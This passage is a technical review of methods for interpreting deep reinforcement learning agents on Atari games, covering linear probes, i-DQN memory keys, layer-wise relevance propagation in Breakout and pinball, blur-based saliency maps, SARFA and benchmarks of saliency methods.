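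Anand and colleagues also probed agents trained on the game score with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that directly makes rewarded actions more likely. Their features averaged 0.27, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network on the same screens. The trained agents did worse in 20 of the 22 games, including Seaquest (0.50 against 0.64), Ms. Pac-Man (0.26 against 0.34) and Space Invaders (0.19 against 0.28).

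Learning from the score appears to destroy information about objects, but I doubt that this is a problem for the agent. The probe on PPO features scored 0.09 in Pong, yet the PPO agent that supplied the screens won by the maximum of 21 points, which it couldn't have done without responding to the ball.

The probe's task may explain the mismatch. Each variable is a byte with 256 possible values, and the probe has to predict the exact value, so an answer one pixel off is as wrong as one on the other side of the screen. Playing the game requires less precision. A hidden unit that tracks the height difference between ball and paddle would be very useful in Pong, but it wouldn't reveal the exact position of either. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary.

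Labels taken from memory have limits too. *OCAtari* (2023) points out that games often shift objects when drawing them, so the stored position isn't always the position on the screen, and that the labels are incomplete for some games. A constant shift wouldn't hurt a probe, because the classifier can learn it, but an enemy missing from the labels can't appear in the results.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports that linear probes of IRIS and DIAMOND, two models that learn to simulate Atari games, explained 97% and 98% of the variation in the ball's position in Pong. But a world model has to predict where the ball will be on the next screen, while a DQN only has to predict the return, so it can ignore the ball whenever its position doesn't affect future points.

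### Information that a network contains but may not use

A successful probe shows that a fact can be read from the hidden activity, not that the network uses it to choose actions. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes a related point about a vision model called DINOv3. Probes of the trained model explained 88% of the variation in objects' positions. Probes of an untrained copy still explained 41% for people, but only 17% for animals, which are smaller. The paper argues that even the gap between the trained and untrained models doesn't show that the trained model represents positions in the simple linear form researchers often infer from such results.

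A researcher can test whether an agent uses a hidden unit by switching the unit off and letting the agent play. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a test on a PPO agent in Pong. The agent's convolutional layers keep their random starting weights, and training changes only the layers after them, a setup that *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) calls a frozen random encoder. The agent still won by about 19 points, and only three units in its first dense layer were ever active.

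That result supports the finding that random filters preserve the positions of objects, at least in a game with one ball and two paddles. The agent is also small enough to examine one unit at a time. The activity of two of its three units clearly differed depending on whether the agent moved up, moved down or stayed still. The third unit's activity was almost the same for all three actions, so a probe for the action would have found almost no information in it. But when the researchers switched that unit off, the average winning margin fell from 19.4 points to 7.4.

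*Emergent Sparsity* explains the drop by the unit's correlation of about 0.5 with the agent's value estimate. I don't think this explanation is sufficient, because a PPO agent uses its value estimate during training but not to choose actions in play. So the unit must have affected the choice of action after all, probably in combination with the other two units. For example, a unit that is active when the ball is close could be equally active before "up" and "down" and still determine how the agent responds to the other two units.

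A DQN uses the same outputs to estimate value and to choose actions. Switching off a unit could lower all the action values equally, which would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, or it could change the gaps between them and possibly the agent's choice of action. A good test would record both the overall shift in the values and any change in the gaps.

### A DQN that stores situations as keys

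Another approach is to change the network to make its contents easier to inspect. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2019) introduced i-DQN, which keeps DQN's convolutional layers but replaces the last step with a small memory. For each action, the memory contains a set of learned keys, each a list of 256 numbers. Each key has a fixed return, usually between −25 and 25.

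The network also turns the current screen into 256 numbers and compares them with every key for an action. Keys that match better get larger weights, and the weights add up to 1. As in C51, the action value is the weighted average of the fixed returns. If three keys with returns of 0, 10 and 25 have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the action value is 18. A key with a return of 25 for the action "right" therefore represents situations where the network expects about 25 points after moving right.

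Another part of i-DQN learns to redraw the game screen from the 256 numbers. Annasamy and Sycara fed the keys into it to picture what each one stands for. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures for a return of 25 contained yellow blobs at many places in the maze, and the places differed for each action. Annasamy and Sycara suggest that the blobs are positions of Ms. Pac-Man and that the network had memorised what to do at each. In Space Invaders, the pictures seemed to contain particular combinations of cannon and alien positions.

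To check the pictures, they found which ones most resembled each screen and compared the action those pictures implied with the one the agent took. In Ms. Pac-Man, the two agreed 31% of the time with colour images and 20% with shrunken greyscale ones. Three actions made up nearly 65% of the agent's moves, so always guessing the most common action would agree at least 21% of the time. The colour pictures therefore capture a little about the agent's choices, and the greyscale ones may capture nothing.

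The 2018 version of *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* gives stronger evidence of memorising. The researchers added a pellet beside a route the agent had followed in training, but the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left, as it had before, and failed to clear the ships. The researchers conclude that the agent "does not really model interactions between objects".

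If that is right, an agent could avoid ghosts even if its value estimates did not respond to them. Because the emulator is deterministic, a route that was safe once will be safe again if Ms. Pac-Man repeats exactly the same moves. Random moves during training disrupt these routes, but an agent might still rely on Ms. Pac-Man's position and ignore most of what the ghosts do.

A plain DQN may rely on memorised positions less than i-DQN does, because i-DQN's design pushes it to sort situations around a limited number of keys. On t-SNE maps, i-DQN's situations formed clear groups for each action, but a Double DQN's did not. The altered scenes were also few, and the researchers picked them by hand after studying the agent's habits.

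### Separate regions for the player and other cars

In *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018) added a module to Rainbow that produces several maps, each scoring every position on the 7×7 grid after the last convolutional layer. The network multiplies the features at each position by that position's score in each map, adds up the results and passes them to the dense layers. Features at low-scoring positions therefore have less influence on the action values. To display a map, the researchers trace its highest score back to the pixels that affect it most.

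In Enduro, one of these maps usually picked out other cars, from a distant one near the horizon to two close by, while another picked out the player's car and a short stretch of road ahead. This division fits the limits of the convolutional layers. A car just in front of the player can share a 36-pixel-wide patch with the player's car, but a car on the horizon may be too far away, in which case the dense layers have to combine the two.

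When only 13 cars remained to reach the day's target, the first map's high scores moved from the cars to the counter of cars remaining. Yang and colleagues saw no noticeable change in the driving. The map of the player's surroundings may have been enough to avoid collisions, or the car features may still have influenced the driving despite their low scores. In either case, a high score for distant cars doesn't mean that the agent needs them at that moment.

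After the agent reached the target, both maps highlighted the flags that mark success, and the agent stopped driving. Passing more cars earns nothing until the next day, so every action then has a similar value. Yang and colleagues attribute the stop to the shift from the road to the flags. The maps alone can't show that this shift caused the stop, because the flags appear just as the rewards end. Adding the flags to a mid-race screen would test whether they make the agent stop.

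## Breakout: attention to ball, paddle and bricks during training

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks near the top. Each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points. The player loses a life only by missing the ball, so the ball and paddle determine whether the player survives the next second or two. The remaining bricks determine how many points the player can still win. Researchers have measured how much a DQN's predictions depend on the ball, paddle and bricks, and how this changes during training.

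### Why a tunnel raises the value

Good players dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball through it. The ball then bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall, breaking bricks without coming back to the paddle. As Zahavy and colleagues point out, the player scores quickly this way and can't lose the ball while it is above the wall. Discounting makes the strategy more attractive because it gives more weight to points scored sooner.

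Some invented numbers show how the return should change as the tunnel grows. Suppose the ball takes 30 decisions to travel from the wall to the paddle and back, and breaks one brick per trip. Once above the wall, it breaks 15 bricks, one every four decisions, and then drops back into an ordinary rally. If the agent never misses, the returns are:

| Situation | Return |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rally, no tunnel | 2.8 |
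| Tunnel needs three more bricks | 5.5 |
| Tunnel needs two more bricks | 6.4 |
| Tunnel needs one more brick | 7.6 |
| Tunnel open, ball 30 decisions from passing through | 9.3 |
| Ball above the wall | 12.6 |

The lower risk of missing the ball explains little of this rise. If the agent misses one ball in 20 and a miss is terminal, the return in an ordinary rally falls from 2.8 to 2.4. Removing that risk would add about 0.5 to the return, while the faster scoring adds nearly 10.

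A miss also loses more value when the tunnel is open. If training treats a lost life as terminal, the loss is 9.3, compared with 2.8 in an ordinary rally. When only one move can save the ball, the action gap should therefore be about three times as large with the tunnel open. In the real game the loss is smaller, because broken bricks stay broken and the next ball can go through the same tunnel.

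The DQN that Zahavy and colleagues studied followed this pattern. Its value estimate rose gradually as fewer bricks remained in the tunnel, and it was highest once the tunnel was complete. In a value trace of the same process from Mnih and colleagues' 2015 paper, the estimate was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, about 21 just before the ball broke through, and above 23 afterwards. A value of 17 corresponds to breaking a brick every six decisions for ever, which is faster than the ball could plausibly travel to the paddle and back, so the estimate either already included reward expected from the tunnel or was too high.

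On Zahavy and colleagues' t-SNE map, three clusters covered the digging of the tunnel. The ball was heading for the tunnel in one, on the right of the screen in another, and bouncing back from the tunnel in the third. Once play entered these clusters, it stayed there until the tunnel was finished. The clusters for later play differed in whether the ball was above or below the wall.

A bug in the emulator sometimes let the ball slip through the wall before the tunnel was complete. The situations that followed had their own cluster, with values as high as those of the other tunnel clusters, so the high values didn't depend on a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the network had learned about the game's dynamics and not only about pixels. A simpler explanation is that the network could have learned to give a high value to screens that show the ball above the wall, without checking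 for an open column, because a ball there leads to quick points however it got there.

### Dividing a prediction among the pixels

Much of the evidence about Breakout comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Unlike a gradient saliency map, LRP divides the output itself among the pixels, and each pixel's share is its relevance.

The method first runs the network on a screen and records the activity of every unit. It then takes one output, such as the value of the chosen action, and works backwards. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. A lower unit may feed into several higher ones, so its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives:

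Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of a higher unit *j*, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of a lower unit *i* to *j*, usually the activity of *i* times the weight connecting them. The sum over *k* covers all the lower units that feed into *j*. The procedure repeats this step layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

Suppose an action value is 6, and two hidden units, A and B, contribute 4 and 2 to it, which are then their relevances. Unit A gets three quarters of its activity from a ball pixel and one quarter from a paddle pixel. For unit B, the proportions are reversed.

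| | From unit A | From unit B | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball pixel | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Paddle pixel | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The pixels' relevances add up to 6, the value of the output, because LRP's conservation rule keeps the total the same from layer to layer. A researcher can therefore add up the relevance of all the pixels in an object and treat the sum as the object's share of the prediction.

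Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied to DQNs a version of LRP that counts only positive contributions, which can hide threats. Suppose a third hidden unit detects that the ball is falling out of reach, and its contribution of −2 lowers the action value from 6 to 4. Units A and B then share the relevance of 4, and the third unit gets none, although it is the only one that responds to the danger. The ball may still have a high relevance, but only through the units that raise the value.

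The usual rule would never give relevance to the dark background, because black pixels have a brightness of zero and contribute nothing. For the first layer, Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used a different rule, which divides relevance according to the squares of the filter's weights and ignores pixel brightness. Empty parts of the screen can receive relevance under this rule, but its position on the map is only accurate to within the patch that a filter covers.

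### From the ball to the tunnel

Lapuschkin and colleagues trained DQNs on Breakout with a public reimplementation of the 2015 agent and made relevance maps at successive stages of training. For each object, they divided the average relevance of its pixels by the average over the whole frame. A ratio of 10 for the ball would mean that its pixels are, on average, ten times as relevant as those in the whole frame.

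Across six training runs, the relevance first concentrated on the ball, which the agent had to follow to stay alive. The paddle became prominent as the agent learned to aim. In the last phase, the relevance moved to the corners of the wall, where the agent had learned to dig tunnels and could score the most points.

A trained agent's maps changed in a similar order within a single game. At first, nearly all the relevance was on the ball. The paddle had strong relevance only briefly, when the ball was coming down and close to it. This fits the action values in Pong, where the choice of move made little difference until the ball was near the paddle.

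The ball moves at twice its initial speed after it hits an exposed brick in the third row. The agent then began to aim at the leftmost column, and relevance appeared on the tunnel as well as the ball. After the tunnel was finished, relevance stayed spread over the area above the wall, even while the ball was below it. Lapuschkin and colleagues see this as clear evidence of the agent's strategy. It is at least consistent with a value estimate that depends on points the agent will win above the wall. Tests that blur the screen also produced maps that highlight tunnelling for an A3C agent. Mirroring the brick wall is a more direct way to check such explanations.

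### What happened after a missed ball

Lapuschkin and colleagues also recorded a case in which the agent missed the ball. The paddle's relevance peaked as the agent moved right to intercept the ball. A smaller peak followed about six decisions later, as the ball passed the paddle and left the screen. After that, the paddle had almost no relevance.

The agent then got stuck. It kept pressing "right" although its paddle was already half hidden at the right edge, so the picture stopped changing and the network kept choosing the same action. The agent had to launch a new ball to continue, but did so only when the paddle was roughly centred or a random action launched one. The share of random actions fell gradually from 100% to 10% during training and stayed at 10% afterwards, which was enough to restart the game. With random actions switched off, the trained agent never restarted it.

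Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of training examples with an almost empty wall. The small difference in value between launching the ball now and waiting may also have contributed. If play after the restart is worth 5, launching the ball now is worth 5 and launching it one decision later is worth 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. An error of about 0.05 is enough to make "right" rank highest, and the same error repeats indefinitely because the screen doesn't change.

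Zahavy and colleagues describe a milder form of getting stuck. With only a few bricks left, their agent often kept the ball bouncing along the same path without losing it, but also without hitting any bricks or scoring.

### A pinball agent that ignored the flippers

In Video Pinball, the player uses flippers to avoid losing the ball at the bottom of the table. Lapuschkin and colleagues' DQN instead steered the ball entirely by nudging the table, and the flippers had almost no relevance throughout the game. The game penalises too much nudging by declaring a "tilt", but the agent stayed below that limit.

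The agent first moved the ball through a passage at the top right four times. Each pass scored points, and the fourth earned an extra ball. During this phase, relevance also fell on the icons at the bottom of the screen that count the passes. After the fourth pass, the agent switched to a similar passage on the left and sent the ball through it repeatedly.

Lapuschkin and colleagues call this highly strategic because the agent secured an extra life before it went on scoring. That interpretation depends on whether losing a ball ended the episode during training, which their description doesn't specify. If it did, the extra ball added nothing to the return, and the agent may have made the four passes only for their points.

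The agent's high score did not show any of this. Lapuschkin and colleagues compare such cases to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his trainer. The pinball strategy did work well within the game's rules, but it would fail on a physical machine, which tilts after a few strong shoves.

### How much four kinds of agent depend on the bricks

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2026) used LRP to compare four learning methods. DQN and QR-DQN learn action values, while A2C and PPO learn a probability for each action. QR-DQN predicts a distribution of returns, as C51 does, but represents it with 50 quantiles. All four methods used the same convolutional layers and 512-unit dense layer. The researchers trained ten agents with each method on each of four games.

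For each agent, the researchers applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to 50 labelled screens in two stages. They first found the units in the dense layer that together accounted for 90% of the output's relevance, then traced each of those units back to the pixels. They added up the relevance within each object to get its share of the agent's attention. In Breakout, the objects were the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score display.

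In all four methods, attention quickly shifted from the bricks and score display to the ball and paddle, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved. The bricks' share of attention later climbed back to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN but stayed at about 20% in A2C and PPO.

This doesn't contradict Lapuschkin and colleagues, who found a DQN's relevance concentrated on the ball. They averaged relevance over each object's pixels, while Beylier and colleagues summed it, which favours large objects. Suppose the ball covers four pixels and the bricks cover 1,000. Even if each ball pixel has 50 times the relevance of a brick pixel, the bricks have 83% of the total. Comparisons between agents are safer, because each object is the same size for every agent.

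Beylier and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other saliency methods and five agents per learning method. DQN and QR-DQN again depended heavily on the bricks, although the bricks' share of the saliency varied. The saliency method SmoothGrad also gave the bricks a larger share in PPO and A2C, possibly because its noisier maps spread saliency from the ball and score display onto the bricks.

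### Changing the colour of the bricks

To find out whether these differences affected play, Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks and measured

Δr = (score with new colours − normal score) / normal score

An agent whose score drops from 200 to 10 has a Δr of −0.95. During training, DQN and QR-DQN came close to −1, which means almost total failure, while A2C and PPO stayed near 0.

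The new colours didn't change how the ball moved or where the paddle had to be, so the DQN agents still had all the information they needed to return the ball. But they could no longer use it well enough to score. The bricks must therefore have affected the differences between action values, not just their general level.

Good scores during training didn't guarantee robustness. DQN levelled off at around 200 points. QR-DQN reached about 400, similar to A2C and PPO, but still failed when the bricks changed colour.

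As a control, Beylier and colleagues changed the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Zahavy and colleagues had found that their DQN's value estimates were sensitive to the score display. They suspected that this was why agents stalled at around 450 points, about half the maximum. At that point the player faces a second wall of bricks, and only the accumulated score distinguishes this wall from the first.

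Both findings can be correct. The score display could raise or lower all the action values together without changing which one is highest. Beylier and colleagues' DQN agents also scored too few points to reach a second wall, so the experiment didn't test the DQN in the situation that worried Zahavy and colleagues.

### Ghosts, aliens and shots

Beylier and colleagues made the same measurements for ghosts, fruit and lives in Ms. Pac-Man, and for aliens, shots and hiding places in Space Invaders. They then tested whether agents trained with the same method had more similar attention profiles than agents trained with different methods. On their scale, 0 means no separation between the methods and 1 means complete separation. The scores were 0.93 for Ms. Pac-Man, 0.90 for Breakout, 0.88 for Space Invaders and 0.80 for Pong.

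Attention to the same objects therefore differed clearly across the four methods. An attention map of a PPO or A2C agent is weak evidence of how much a DQN depends on ghosts or aliens, even if both agents play equally well.

A large share of the relevance for ghosts also wouldn't show that the agent had learned to avoid them. Like Lapuschkin and colleagues, Beylier and colleagues counted only positive contributions for the Atari games. If a ghost's only effect is to lower the value of the chosen action, it gets little or no relevance, while a blue ghost that is worth points can get a lot. Their labels put both kinds of ghost in one category.

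An object's size also affects the attention measured. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in a custom version of Pong, an A2C agent's attention to it was higher even before training began. Making the ball faster avoids this problem because the objects look the same. With the faster ball, the agent learned to pay more attention to its own paddle, which Beylier and colleagues attribute to the smaller margin for reaching the ball.

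### Does replay memory explain the difference?

DQN and QR-DQN learn from a replay memory, while A2C and PPO learn only from recent play. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already linked the emergence of the tunnel strategy to the size of this memory and the depth of the network. Beylier and colleagues suggest that repeated training on stored steps amplifies rare but informative events, such as particular brick patterns.

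They tested the idea by training DQN and QR-DQN agents with memories of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and one million steps. The bricks' share of attention rose from about 25% with small memories to about 60% with large ones. Among DQN agents that played about equally well, those with smaller memories also coped better with recoloured bricks. This is better evidence than the comparison between methods, because only the memory changed. But each setting had only three agents. The effect was also weaker for QR-DQN, so something else must contribute to that agent's dependence on the bricks.

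The experiment also doesn't show that rare events are the reason, because the variety of walls in memory could explain the result instead. A memory of 100 steps covers less than seven seconds of play, during which the wall hardly changes. The bricks then explain little of the difference in return between stored steps, so training does little to make the network use them. A memory of 100,000 steps covers nearly two hours of play and many different walls, so the number of bricks left helps predict future points.

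The variety of walls can't be the whole explanation, because A2C and PPO trained on 100 parallel games and so also had many different walls. But their action outputs only have to indicate which move is better, which depends mainly on the ball and paddle. A DQN's outputs must also predict how many points are still to come, which depends on the bricks too.

A2C and PPO have a separate output for the value of the situation, so applying LRP to that output could test this explanation. If predicting future points draws attention to the bricks, they should receive a much larger share of the attention in the value output than in the outputs that choose the action.

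## Blurring parts of the screen: which regions matter and how far the maps can be trusted

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) blurred one small part of the screen at a time and measured how much this changed the action and value outputs of an agent similar to A2C. This produced a separate map for each output.

Their agents used A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) rather than DQN. A3C trains one network with two outputs. The policy output, or actor, gives each action a score, which the network converts into a probability. The value output, or critic, estimates the return if the agent keeps playing as it does now. The network receives one 80×80 greyscale frame at a time, and a recurrent layer of 256 units carries information over from earlier frames, whereas a DQN has only its stack of four frames.

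### From a blurred spot to a map

Covering a patch with a grey square would hide the object there but also add a new one with sharp edges. Greydanus and colleagues instead mix the frame I with a blurred copy of it, A:

Φ(I, i, j) = I · (1 − M) + A · M

The formula applies to each pixel separately. M is a mask centred on the position (i, j), shaped like a bell curve with a standard deviation of five pixels. It replaces the frame with the blurred copy near the centre and leaves it unchanged far away. The blurring spreads each pixel's brightness over its surroundings, with a standard deviation of three pixels.

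A ball of 2×2 pixels with brightness 1 on a black background has a brightness of only about 0.07 in the blurred copy, so a mask centred on the ball almost erases it. If the mask peaks at 1 and its centre is five pixels away, M is about 0.61 at the ball, and the ball's brightness falls to 1 × 0.39 + 0.07 × 0.61 = 0.43.

The network then runs on the altered frame, with its memory of earlier frames intact. Two formulas turn the changes into saliency:

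Policy saliency = ½ · Σ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

Value saliency = ½ · (V − V′)²

Here uₐ is the score of action *a* before conversion to probabilities, V is the value estimate, and primes mark the results for the blurred frame. Suppose blurring the ball changes three action scores from 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 to 1.4, 0.9 and −1.0, and the value estimate from 5.0 to 4.4. The policy saliency at that spot is then ½ × (0.36 + 0.16 + 0) = 0.26, and the value saliency is ½ × 0.36 = 0.18.

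The researchers repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which gave 256 spots per frame, and enlarged the result to cover the screen. They usually drew policy saliency in blue and value saliency in red. In the code notebook for *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus (2017) multiplies the policy map by 200 and the value map by 100 before drawing them, so a viewer can't compare the brightness of the two colours.

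Blurring barely changes large uniform areas. The middle of a wide wall looks much the same afterwards, so it can stay dark on the map even if the agent would play very differently without it.

### What the A3C agents depended on

The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent in over 95% of games, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. Greydanus and colleagues concluded from the saliency maps that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the ball and the opponent always behave in the same way. As the ball approached, almost all the saliency was on the agent's own paddle, and very little was on the ball. After the kill shot, all of it was around the ball. From watching the agent play, they had thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

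Another possible explanation is that the agent's recurrent layer still holds information about the ball's earlier positions, which blurring the ball in one frame doesn't remove. That information may be enough to predict where the ball will arrive. In a separate test, the researchers reduced the activity of the memory cells by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this affected the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle, but they warn that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

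In Space Invaders, the actor's saliency map highlighted one alien, and the critic's map then shifted to the same alien shortly before the agent hit it. Both maps also tended to highlight the area above the ship. Greydanus and colleagues suggest this area could show whether the ship had cover from enemy fire or a clear shot. For agents halfway through training, the maps highlighted the shield in front of the ship instead, and these agents seemed to fire upwards without aiming.

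In the Breakout maps, the actor's saliency settled on the ball and paddle during training, while the critic's appeared on the upper left of the wall, where the agent dug its tunnel. At least for A3C, this fits the idea that predicting future points makes a network depend on the bricks, which may explain why the bricks matter more to some agents than to others.

The tunnel also became salient suddenly. In one game the value map was almost dark, but 20 frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall, and continued to for the next 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues had expected possible tunnel sites to stand out from early in the game, but they describe the agent as entering a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

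The method also gave a possible reason why A3C stayed below human level in some games. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents relied on the corridors they had cleared of dots, apparently to track their own position, but not on the ghosts. In Enduro, an agent relied on the distant mountains instead of a nearby car. Greydanus and colleagues point out that being caught by a ghost brings a reward of zero, which may be too weak a signal. An agent that dies still loses the points it would have scored later, but a poor player would have scored few.

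### A cue that the researchers planted

To check the method, Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, whose brightness indicated which move an expert agent would make. They trained one group of agents to copy the expert with these hints and a control group with random hint pixels. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level. The researchers couldn't tell the groups apart by watching them play, but the groups' saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested.

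They also showed 31 students videos of two such Breakout agents, first without the maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| The control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

Seven of the 31 students account for the shift. Every student saw the maps second, so seeing the videos again may also have helped. The hint test is good evidence that blurring can expose a strong, isolated cue. It doesn't show whether blurring also gives a correct picture of several ghosts with smaller, overlapping effects.

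### A bright enemy may be good or bad news

The square in the value formula removes the sign of the change, as the absolute values do in the Enduro maps. Blurring an enemy that is about to hit the player might raise the estimate from 5.0 to 5.6, while blurring one that the player is about to shoot might lower it from 5.0 to 4.4. The value saliency is 0.18 in both cases, so a map can't show whether the network has learned that an enemy is dangerous or worth points. Plotting V − V′ without the square would show this with no extra computation.

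Squaring also exaggerates differences. A change of 1 produces 100 times the saliency of a change of 0.1, so an enemy with a modest effect can look irrelevant beside a ball with a large effect.

Researchers have applied a method called integrated gradients to an agent playing CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, so the agent's value estimate is roughly its chance of reaching it. The method raises the activity of a hidden layer from zero to its actual level in small steps, and measures how strongly the value responds to each unit at each step. This gives each unit a positive or negative contribution, and the contributions add up to the total change in value. The agent was trained with PPO and CoinRun is not an Atari game, so the results don't carry over directly to a DQN.

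Coins usually raised the value estimate, while enemies and buzzsaws usually lowered it. At one point, the estimate dropped from 94% to 85% for a single step. The attribution traced the drop mainly to the crouching player, whom the network had mistaken for a buzzsaw. When the researchers edited the network's weights to block its buzzsaw feature, the agent failed 12.76% of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. The agent had therefore been using this feature to avoid buzzsaws.

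A positive or negative sign can still mislead. If a coin and a long wall always appear together and should jointly raise the value by 2%, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. CoinRun also generates its levels at random. An agent trained on only 100 fixed levels had features that were much harder to interpret, and a DQN on Atari gets even less variety.

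### Maps that barely depend on the output weights

A map can look reasonable and still misrepresent what the agent relies on. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a comparison with recordings of human gaze, in which agents' maps became more like human attention as the agents learned. Beylier and colleagues add that these were PPO agents and that their scores rose as the similarity did. But an agent could play well without using the screen as people do, and a map that resembled human attention would then be misleading.

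Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested maps without relying on human judgement. They trained a DQN on each of four games (Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout), with rescaled instead of clipped rewards, and compared five methods:

- Occlusion Sensitivity paints over a small patch and records how much the value of the chosen action falls.
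- Noise Sensitivity is their name for the blur method. They applied its policy formula to the DQN's action values.
- RISE hides random parts of the screen many times and scores each pixel by the action values obtained when it was visible.
- LIME divides the screen into regions of similar pixels, deletes different combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the results.
- SARFA compares the effect on the chosen action with the effect on the others.

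In the first test, Huber and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. After each step, they made new maps for 1,000 situations per game and measured how similar the new maps were to the originals. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal.

Most of the methods passed the test, producing different maps when the network's weights were randomized. LIME's maps stayed similar on one of three measures, probably because LIME divides a given screen into the same regions whatever the weights are. The blur method's maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer determines which action ranks highest. Painting spots black instead of blurring them made almost no difference, but measuring only the chosen action's value made the maps depend much more on the weights.

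Huber and colleagues attribute the problem to the sum over all actions. If blurring a spot changes the last hidden layer a lot, almost any set of output weights will produce large changes in some of the action values, so the sum of the squared changes will be large. The map then mostly measures how much the hidden activity changed. They found this for the policy formula on DQNs and didn't test the separate value formula or the A3C agents.

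### Separating the action from the situation

Measuring only the chosen action's value creates another problem, because a Q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is in that situation. Suppose three actions have values of 10.2, 10.0 and 9.8. Removing object A lowers all three values by 1, while removing object B lowers only the highest, to 9.9. Object A has the larger effect on the chosen action's value, but only removing object B changes which action the agent chooses.

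Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to deal with this. They give an example from chess, where removing the white queen changes the value of every move although she plays no part in the tactic behind the best one. SARFA first converts the action values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

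where the sum covers all actions *b*. It then measures how much the chosen action's share falls when a feature is removed, Δp = P(s, a) − P(s′, a), where *s′* is the altered situation. If all the values fall by the same amount, the shares don't change and Δp is 0.

A second factor reduces the score if the change rearranges the other actions among themselves. SARFA calculates shares for those actions alone and compares them before and after the change using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The two parts combine into

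K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2 · K · Δp / (K + Δp)

which is high only if both K and Δp are high.

To see what this means for threats, suppose Ms. Pac-Man has four possible moves, each worth 5 if no ghost is near, and chooses "right". The table compares the value formula of Greydanus and colleagues, applied to a DQN's highest action value, with the object map of Iyer and colleagues, which takes the chosen action's value with the ghost present and subtracts its value without the ghost.

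| Effect of the ghost | Value saliency | Object map | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "right" is safe; the other moves are worth 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Only "left" is deadly, worth 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| No move is safe; all are worth 0.5 | 10.1 | −4.5 | 0 |

SARFA highlights the ghost that Ms. Pac-Man can still escape, which the other two methods miss, but it gives no score to a ghost that lowers the value of every action equally. Anyone looking for threats in a DQN therefore needs both kinds of map.

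SARFA's scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. If all the values in the first row were a tenth as large, the agent would make the same choice, but the score would fall from 0.84 to 0.18.

Puri and colleagues list other limits. The method removes things, so it can't show the importance of an empty space, such as an open corridor Ms. Pac-Man could escape through. It also tests one feature at a time. If two ghosts follow each other down a corridor, removing either one leaves the danger in place, so both may score close to zero.

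Their main evidence comes from chess. Forty players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA maps, 57% with no map, 41% with maps based on Greydanus and colleagues' formulas, and 25% with maps based on Iyer and colleagues' formula. They describe the Iyer maps as marginally better than no map, which contradicts these figures. For Atari, they published example maps of Greydanus's A3C agents, so the evidence for DQNs comes from Huber and colleagues.

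### Which maps found the pixels that mattered

In their second test, Huber and colleagues started with a fully covered screen and uncovered 84 of its 7,056 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranked highest. After each step, they ran the DQN and recorded its output for the chosen action. If the map ranks the right pixels highest, the output rises early and the area under its curve is large.

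They recorded two outputs. The Q-value, divided by its value for the full screen, mainly reflects the situation. The advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average over all actions, reflects the choice of action. These are the average areas when the covered screen was black:

| Game and output | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
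| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
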